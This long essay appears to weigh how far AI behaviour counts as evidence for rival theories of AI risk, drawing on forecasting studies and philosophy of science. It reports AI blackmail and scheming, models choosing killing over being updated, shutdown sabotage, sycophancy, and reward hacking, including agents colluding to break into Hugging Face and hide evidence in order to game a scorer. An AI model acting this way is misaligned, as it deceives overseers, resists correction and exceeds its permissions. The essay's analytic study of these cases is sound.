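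Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, treat expertise as knowing where to look rather than already knowing the answer. In the latest version of the paper, from September 2026, a self-described expert names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. They prove that if experts can't learn more before answering, no contract that every expert would accept can deter any fraud, whatever the fraud believes. If experts can learn enough, easily enough, such a contract can deter some frauds, though never all of them.

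Their example has two possible outcomes and two models, each giving a different outcome a probability of 3/4. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model three times in four. Suppose the penalty is £80, the payment is £36 and the study costs £4. Someone who can't decide between the models and can't learn more has an even chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose £4 and declines. An equally undecided expert who runs the study cuts that chance to 3/8 and expects to gain £2.

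A good question for anyone with a theory about a distant end state is what they would look at next and how the result would change their forecast. The question helps only if someone can run a pilot study that bears on the final outcome. If two theories predict the same result for every study that anyone could run before the end, an expert on that end state can't learn anything from those studies that a fraud couldn't also learn.

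Stewart later showed that a tester can generally tell experts from frauds if she starts with a prior about which processes are likely and accepts a small risk, judged by that prior, of failing a real expert. That won't help two people who disagree mainly about the prior, because each would set up the test differently.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes a test in which an expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about how often something will happen. For the kinds of theory that statisticians normally use, an expert who knows the process can pass this test, and an ignorant one can't cheat his way through it. Yudkowsky and Soares would find it hard to name such a date, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive.

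## Predictions made beforehand and explanations given afterwards

Suppose someone writes down the results of ten coin tosses before anyone tosses the coin, and gets all ten right. The chance of doing this by guessing is only 1 in 1,024, so the list suggests that its writer knows something about how the coin will land. The same list written after the tosses would fit them equally well but would not suggest this. The philosopher Patrick Maher used an example like this in 1988 to argue that successful prediction supports a theory more than accommodation, which is fitting a theory to facts already known.

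John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it beforehand. Mill thought that fulfilled predictions mostly impress the uninformed, and Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On their view, support depends on the logical relation between theory and evidence, not on which came first. Suppose two chemists independently write down the same equation, one before an experiment and the other after it. Both versions make the same claims, so it would be strange if one were more probable than the other. The likelihood ratio also has no term for when a theory was proposed.

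The history of physics gives this view some support. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The difference is about 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in 1915, and physicists rightly took the result as strong evidence for the theory, although astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years. The theory contained no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

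### Why the date can matter

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained in 2004 how both sides can be partly right. Their paper, *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, is about what happens when a flexible theory fits the accidental errors in data as well as the real patterns. Such a theory matches the old data closely but predicts new data badly.

Suppose a bean plant is 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm tall on its first four days, and a child who measures it carelessly writes down 2, 1, 4 and 3. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all four readings, but it predicts a height of −10 cm on the fifth day. The best straight line misses every reading but predicts 4 cm, which is much closer to the plant's actual height of 5 cm.

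The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to allow for this in the 1970s. Under fairly general conditions, we can estimate how well a model will predict new data with

log(probability of the old data at the best fit) − k

where k is how many adjustable numbers the model has. Each extra number has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Annie has all the data when she builds her theory, while Penny builds hers from part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. Annie may have fitted her theory to errors anywhere in the data. Penny can't have fitted errors she had not yet seen, so her success is evidence that her theory doesn't overfit. We need this evidence less when we can inspect how each scientist built her theory. If we can see exactly how Annie chose hers, and she balanced fit against simplicity properly, Penny's successful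 prediction gives us no further reason to prefer Penny's theory.

We can't inspect the work in this way when a theory consists of words. Nobody can count the adjustable numbers in a claim that AIs have "alien drives", or in the reply that their drives are human. The meanings of "alien" and "human" can shift to fit a new fact without anyone noticing, so the date of a prediction matters more in this dispute than it did for Einstein.

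### Lakatos on absorbing surprises

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

Lakatos didn't regard such changes as cheating. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier told him to and found Neptune within one degree of the spot. Le Verrier later explained Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

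Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes lead to novel predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its changes only explain surprises after the event. He gave Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised country and workers to grow poorer. When the revolution came in Russia and living standards rose, they explained both, but their explanations didn't help them predict anything new. Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme, and he allowed that it might recover.

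Barnett and colleagues make much the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that the two didn't anticipate language models or how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always kept them vague, but think the result is the same either way.

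Yudkowsky accepts that advance predictions deserve credit. In a conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured a rival view of AI progress. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction".

### Six behaviours and two explanations

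The main evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer from existing AIs is on their book's companion website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. Because they think an AI with strange drives would usually be just as helpful as one that truly wanted to help, they look at unusual cases, of which they list six. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are "distinctly human", though they spell out the human parallel only for Grok. It isn't hard to supply the others:

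| What the AI did | A human parallel |
|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, forged legal documents and left itself secret notes | Employees who fear dismissal sometimes do the same |
| Nine of ten models, in a scenario that Anthropic invented, chose to kill a person rather than accept an update | People kill to save themselves |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologised and then cheated again | Students cheat and apologise |
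| Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Hitler was a real person |
| ChatGPT flattered its users extravagantly after an update | Courtiers flatter kings |
| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide | Cult leaders do this to their followers |

Yudkowsky and Soares compiled the list after the events, so we should ask how easily the theory of alien drives could have fitted a different list. They describe the drives as aiming at ends that nobody intended, which means that almost any serious fault in an AI would count in the theory's favour.

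The word "human" is just as broad. Companies train chatbots on an enormous amount of human writing, which describes nearly everything people have done or imagined. Whatever a chatbot does, somebody can probably find a person who did something similar.

The two sides also compare the theory with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the claim that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the six cases are good evidence against that claim. Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory that AIs have human drives, and the six cases hardly help us choose between these two theories.

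Another list on the same web page helps more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models praise highly, and long conversations between models can turn into very strange gibberish. These quirks are much harder to call human, and Barnett and colleagues don't discuss them. They do discuss "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make an AI break its rules, but reply that we have no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to face inputs selected in this hostile way.

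#### Replies to the human reading

S.K.'s reply to the essay adds another strange example, in which a version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. S.K. doesn't think Grok's behaviour was ordinary either. The instruction that allegedly set it off was only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. doesn't find the human reading reassuring, because if AIs have human drives, giving them good values might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism.

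One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and called the dispute over alien preferences a red herring. The reader argued that people's preferences overlap only partly, so a superintelligent human would also be dangerous. Another reader objected that this is a different argument from the one in the book. Both have a point. The new argument may well be better, but if pessimists switch to it, the six behaviours are no longer evidence for their conclusion in particular, because it would follow whether the drives were alien or human.

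*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two sides. It suggests that AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. But it says that relying on such AIs to turn down chances to gain power over us would be extremely dangerous if they were smarter than people. So someone can accept the theory of alien drives and still think catastrophe is far from certain.

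Another objection on the forum was that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting that AIs would cheat. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. So people who trained AIs by reward knew about this kind of failure before MIRI existed. MIRI's rivals could have made the same prediction, so it wasn't novel.

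#### What researchers have learned since

The blackmail case has become weaker evidence. Ars Technica (2026) reported, in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, that Anthropic now traces the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is right, the model was imitating fictional machines. The behaviour would then have a human source without reflecting a human drive, so the explanation doesn't fit either theory neatly.

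Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This doesn't make the result false, but researchers who search for a vivid example may well find one whichever theory is true, and then the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Something similar happened with a prediction that did come first. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would tend to resist shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, later got models to sabotage a shutdown mechanism and pointed to his paper. The researcher Neel Nanda looked into the experiment and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. Omohundro had predicted that AIs would resist because resisting served their goals, so resistance caused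 by confusion doesn't confirm his prediction, even if the behaviour looks the same.

The evidence of cheating has held up better. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, examined the written reasoning of models that cheated in its evaluations. It concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that the models knew their users didn't want this and cheated anyway. People at MIRI had long said that an AI could know what we want without caring about it, but how far this finding supports them depends on what exactly they had predicted.

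### What the theory predicted about human values

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, October 2023) asks whether MIRI's researchers should have become more hopeful after OpenAI released GPT-4 earlier that year. This language model usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions.

Barnett distinguished three achievements: an AI that understands human values, a system people can consult that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and an AI that cares about those values and acts on them. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and that it had always thought making an AI care would be hard. But he claimed that MIRI had also thought the second achievement would be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to it. The second differs from the first because an AI might understand human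 values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good.

#### The older texts

Barnett relied partly on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and she is thrown out instead of carried to safety. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky wrote. He argued that describing all the judgements you would make about such outcomes would take a great deal of information.

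Barnett also quoted a 2016 paper by Soares: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares recalled the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said.

MIRI's side can quote old texts too. MIRI wrote in its 2017 technical agenda that understanding the intended goals isn't enough, because "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". It compared a system that only understands the goals to people, who can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without losing interest in birth control. In the abstract of the same 2016 paper that Barnett quoted, Soares wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily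 act as intended".

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, wrote an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which both sides cite as support. The title seems to support MIRI's account of what it had always said. But Barnett pointed out that the genie in the essay cares about the goal its programmers wrote down and not about what they meant by it, so writing down the right goal was part of the problem.

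#### The answers

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of human wishes mattered because it meant that something more complicated had to go in. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine might use them if anyone could build it, but they shouldn't make us much more hopeful that someone will. He admitted that nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4, and said this was why their old explanations didn't rule out Barnett's reading. He again appealed to the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than the path.

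Soares thought GPT-4's answers to ethical questions didn't address the hard part, which is finding goals that would still be good if a very powerful machine pursued them as far as it could. Barnett asked him to name something that people could do but AIs couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with an indirect answer, such as doing what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He said this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, but it is the kind of advance prediction Barnett had asked for.

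Bensinger answered that a program can also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up what is good. Nobody thinks telephones solve the problem of AI, so Barnett needed to show how GPT-4 would help solve it. Bensinger also explained why he expected understanding to come more easily than good values. An AI with false beliefs will make mistakes in many areas, and training will correct them, but an AI with bad values can be as good at astrophysics as one with good values. Critics replied that training can punish bad behaviour as directly as it punishes false beliefs.

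#### The prediction that did fail

In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a user named gallabytes accused Yudkowsky of having thought that AIs would not understand human concepts until just before they became superintelligent, or even after. Barnett found some support for this in a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky approvingly repeated the line that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

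Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early, and wrote that it was "fine to say that this is a falsified prediction". He denied that they had ever considered language a major part of the problem of making AI safe. Another commenter thought even the timing prediction might not have been falsified, because the 2010 remark came from a discussion in which "modestly harder" meant a few decades.

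The texts support Yudkowsky on what a superintelligence would understand, which Barnett never disputed. They also support Barnett's claim that people at MIRI described the middle task as hard and unsolved. A year later, one sympathetic reviewer accepted Barnett's claim, writing that around 2007 "we" had thought it impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form, and had learned by 2023 that a language model can do it. Barnett, looking back at the same time, stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly.

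However, none of the older texts gives the probability that an AI short of superintelligence could do this, so we can't work out how much GPT-4 should have changed anybody's mind. Soares attributed less than 20% of the problem to choosing a goal worth pursuing. If that was also his view in 2016, even completely solving that part would leave most of his pessimism intact. Another commenter in the discussion counted language models as a small reason for hope, but the rise of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems think.

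In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of MIRI's programme is the claim that it is very difficult to make an AI care about the right things. GPT-4 did not affect that claim, but the assumptions in the protective belt around it, about when machines would understand language and how literally they would take instructions, have changed. Whether the programme is degenerating depends on whether the new version has led to predictions that came true. The best candidate is METR's finding that models knowingly cheat, for which MIRI deserves partial credit. MIRI had written years earlier that an AI could know what people wanted and still not do it, but it was describing far more capable machines and gave no date.

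### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, summarises the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Over one week, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack that grew out of this collaboration. The Decoder had reported earlier, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked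 so they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. They tried to hide the evidence in several ways, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to that week and to a set of questions about the agents' behaviour, although the agents had used such message boards since May. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the model behind most of the activity. They also relied on OpenAI's own models to read many of the records, and found that these readings tended to be too favourable to the agents.

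A LessWrong curator wrote in the forum's discussion of the investigation that people had predicted such behaviour long ago. The agents were resourceful, cooperated with each other, and pursued a rather dull goal without regard for what the people who set the task wanted. But the curator admitted to not having predicted the details, such as how the agents would reason or recruit one another, or that this would happen as early as 2026.

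Others put more of the blame on the test. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into by the intended route. One commenter called impossible tasks a standard way to make AIs cheat, and wanted OpenAI to retire the test. If impossible tasks are the main cause, the behaviour shows less about the drives of AIs in general and more about what they do when given a task they can't complete honestly.

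Some details even fit the human reading. Agents appealed to honour and fairness, and at least one refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. The incident also did not contradict what Barnett and colleagues had written eight months earlier. They had listed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) among the most plausible future risks from AI, but insisted that it was a long way from human extinction. Both sides had therefore allowed for agents that cheat, but neither had publicly predicted an attack by hundreds of them.

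### Scoring three observations

We can compare the theory of alien drives with the theory of human drives by writing down how probable each makes three observations, starting with a strict version of each theory. The strict alien theory includes the claim, which Barnett finds in the older texts, that AIs will follow instructions too literally unless somebody specifies human values in full. The strict human theory includes the claim that training mostly gives AIs the values their trainers want.

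| Observation | Alien drives | Human drives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023, chatbots usually did what people meant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| In 2025, models cheated on tests although they knew their users objected | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| In July 2026, hundreds of agents joined an attack in order to cheat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

These numbers are illustrative, but each is defensible. The human theory gets 0.4 for the cheating because people cheat too, and because researchers have known since the 1990s that it is easy to reward cheating by accident. Both theories get a low figure for the attack because hardly anyone expected anything so specific. The figures for the attack assume that we already know about the earlier cheating, so that we don't count much the same fact twice.

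If the theories start with equal odds, the three observations multiply those odds by 1/3 × 2 × 3 = 2, making them 2 to 1 in favour of alien drives.

| Wording | Odds, alien to human | Probability of alien drives |
|---|---|---|
| Both theories strict | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Alien theory makes no claim about how chatbots follow instructions | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Alien theory makes no claim about anything before superintelligence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
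| Human theory counts cheating, alone or in groups, as a human weakness | 1 to 3 | 25% |

In the second row, a supporter of the alien theory adopts Yudkowsky's reading for the first observation, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.9, but keeps the strict wording for the other two. In the third row, the supporter applies that reading consistently, so none of the observations counts for or against the theory. In the last row, a supporter of the human theory raises two of its probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.1 to 0.3, while the alien theory keeps its strict wording. The odds in the second row are 18 times those in the last, although the evidence is the same in both.

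Each change sounds reasonable by itself. But Turner's argument showed that an observation and its opposite can't both support a theory, so we can test each change by asking what its supporters would have said if the opposite had happened. If chatbots had taken every instruction literally, with disastrous results, would pessimists have said that this had no bearing on their theory? If AIs had never cheated, would optimists have refused to count that as a sign that training works?

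The choice of wording also affects the forecast of extinction. Suppose the theory of alien drives replaces the premise that AIs will have goals their makers did not intend, and the other four premises of the argument together have a probability of 50%. The probability of extinction by this route is then about 13% with the wording in the last row and 43% with that in the second row.

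## Finding nearer questions on which rival views disagree

People can avoid much of this arguing over wording by picking a question and agreeing on what each answer would mean before anyone knows the answer. A question like this is a crux if it will be answered fairly soon and the answer would change somebody's belief about the distant outcome.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to look for cruxes about AI. Eleven were sceptics, who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and many of them researched its safety. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million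 years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

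The forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even the concerned group's change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously, which they could have noticed without joining the project.

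Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason, because at the end each side listed the best arguments for both views, and the lists matched well. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects don't report many changes of belief either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

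### How much an answer is worth

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, the participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers could then use the averaging rule behind Turner's argument to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

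Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average weighted by probability is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches their current forecast, as it should.

The value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. It uses a scoring rule that gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If p is the present forecast, and a and b are the forecasts after a yes and a no, then

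value of information = P(yes) × D(a, p) + P(no) × D(b, p)

where D(x, p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)). This D is the expected gain in score from switching from p to x, if x is right. In the example, using natural logarithms, D is about 0.123 for a yes and 0.0057 for a no, so the value is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562. The crux is therefore worth about 5% of what a perfect oracle would be worth, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the less likely answer.

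Rosenberg and colleagues give this example because at least half of the concerned participants had a question that was about this informative or more so. For at least half of the sceptics, the best question was about 10% as informative as an oracle that reveals the outcome. A question that informative might, for example, have a 20% chance of raising someone's forecast from 1% to 3.4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4%.

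These personal favourites differed a good deal. Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the danger. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. Each group would be most impressed if people like themselves changed their minds, presumably because that would mean someone had found convincing evidence. That is reasonable, but such questions make poor cruxes because they don't specify what the evidence would be.

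Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, although people often discuss AI's effect on growth as if it were relevant to the danger.

### Closing the gap between two people

The answer to a question can inform one person without bringing two people closer to agreement. A question's value of discrimination measures how much less the two can expect to disagree once they know the answer. It is negative if they can expect to disagree more.

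The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AIs can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases), were the pair with the median result:

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
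| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators conclude that AIs have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would reach this conclusion, and Yael thought 31.5%. The organisers used the geometric mean of the odds to combine these into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with logarithms instead of subtraction, and on that measure the crux should close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points.

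A yes would push Yael and Blake further apart, because it would alarm Yael and barely move Blake. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only because both think a no is more likely, and a no would reassure Yael. Most sceptics would take a yes more seriously than Blake would. Their median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance.

Answering some questions would widen the gap. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. This looks like the kind of disagreement Barnett was asking for, but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign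 that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. A crux can bring people together only if they assign it different probabilities but would interpret it in the same way.

The two groups make different predictions despite the low figure of 5%. On the METR question, the concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. An onlooker who sees evaluators reach that conclusion should multiply the odds on the concerned group's picture of AI by 25. If evaluators never reach it, the odds on the sceptics' picture should be multiplied by 1.3. So the question could be a very good test of who understands the next few years, even though the participants would still disagree about 2100 afterwards.

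All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and there are signs that they don't. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast without any disasters. They also often said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several then lowered them because of the attention governments were paying to AI.

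The questions can probably be improved. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to write new ones. They found that, for predicting extinction, their average question due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Only eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

### The same disagreement over a thousand years

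The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the world's population and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant thought there was a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic thought 30%.

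| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450.

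Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, which end-state theories usually leave open. But they do not agree about extinction. They put the chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100 at 12% and 0.02%, and the 30% and the 40% also include worlds in which people survive but are miserable.

The sceptics' later dates also explain why questions due in 2030 were of so little use. Someone who expects the trouble to start in the 23rd century learns almost nothing about it from seven years without any.

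### The questions due in 2030, seen from late 2026

One question already has an answer, apart from a formality. The participants had to say whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a remaining Millennium Prize problem, a remaining problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The rules still require a panel to decide that the AI supplied the key pieces.

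AI has solved perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and the sceptics' forecasts of this were better. Their median was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in the sceptics' favour. But neither group thought the result would say much about the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved the problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. By the participants' own estimates, then, the result should leave their disagreement about as large as it was.

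Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it had sought power in one of several listed ways, which include hacking on its own initiative. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the behaviour described, but the question resolves yes only if the developer also tried to disable or destroy the system because of it. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030, unless evaluators reach a positive conclusion sooner.

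### Testing one link: nuclear winter

When researchers can't safely test a whole theory, they may still be able to test one step of it on a smaller scale. In 1983, five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could darken the sky and bring freezing temperatures far from any explosion. For this to happen, the smoke would have to rise above the weather, because rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere, and then stay up for months or years.

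In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan had warned that enough smoke might reach the upper atmosphere to damage harvests across South Asia. At noon it was pitch dark near the fires, and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees. But research aircraft found almost all the smoke in the lower atmosphere, where it soon cleared, and Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan later listed this forecast among his mistakes.

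Supporters of the theory could answer that scattered oil wells don't heat the air the way a burning city does. That may be true, but Sagan had used the theory to warn about those wells, so the result should have lowered people's confidence at least in his understanding of how smoke rises.

Wildfires in western Canada provided better evidence in August 2017, when they sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Soot in the smoke absorbed sunlight and warmed the surrounding air, which lifted the smoke to 23 kilometres within two months. Models of nuclear winter had assumed that smoke would rise in this way. Satellites could detect the smoke for more than eight months, but it vanished about 40% sooner than a standard model predicted because chemical reactions destroyed part of it.

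A proxy test like this one strengthens only the link it tests, so researchers still dispute how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise that high. The METR question is also a proxy test. It concerns what AIs can do, so a yes would leave open what a far more capable AI would want.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could be catastrophic, but he expected it to transform the world through fast, fairly smooth growth. Yudkowsky expected something closer to business as usual followed by a sudden end. In 2021 they tried to find a nearer-term question on which their predictions differed, and it took a surprising amount of work.

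Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including whether measurable trends in AI would break and where the industry's profits would come from. Yudkowsky cared less about such things and pointed out that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. Christiano granted that they might agree about the near future, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had looked the way he predicted. Christiano also thought it was an important difference if his own view had consequences for near-term questions and Yudkowsky's had none.

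Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one such question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had solved five of that year's problems, enough for gold. Neither AI solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Christiano had given only a 4% chance that one would.

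Yudkowsky won, by a likelihood ratio of about 2. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is equivalent because one bit doubles the odds. Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI overtakes people very quickly, from about 30% to about 50%.

This is a good way to bet, because it commits the loser to a particular change of mind. But one bet can settle little about the end state. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's change and thinks that extinction is 60% likely after a sudden takeoff and 20% likely after a gradual one. Their probability of extinction rises from 32% to 40%. Someone who thinks both kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous shouldn't change their estimate. The medal was also no evidence about whether an AI would have good goals.

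### A path with dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. During 2027 AIs take over programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent. The scenario has two endings. In one the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other people slow down in time and keep control.

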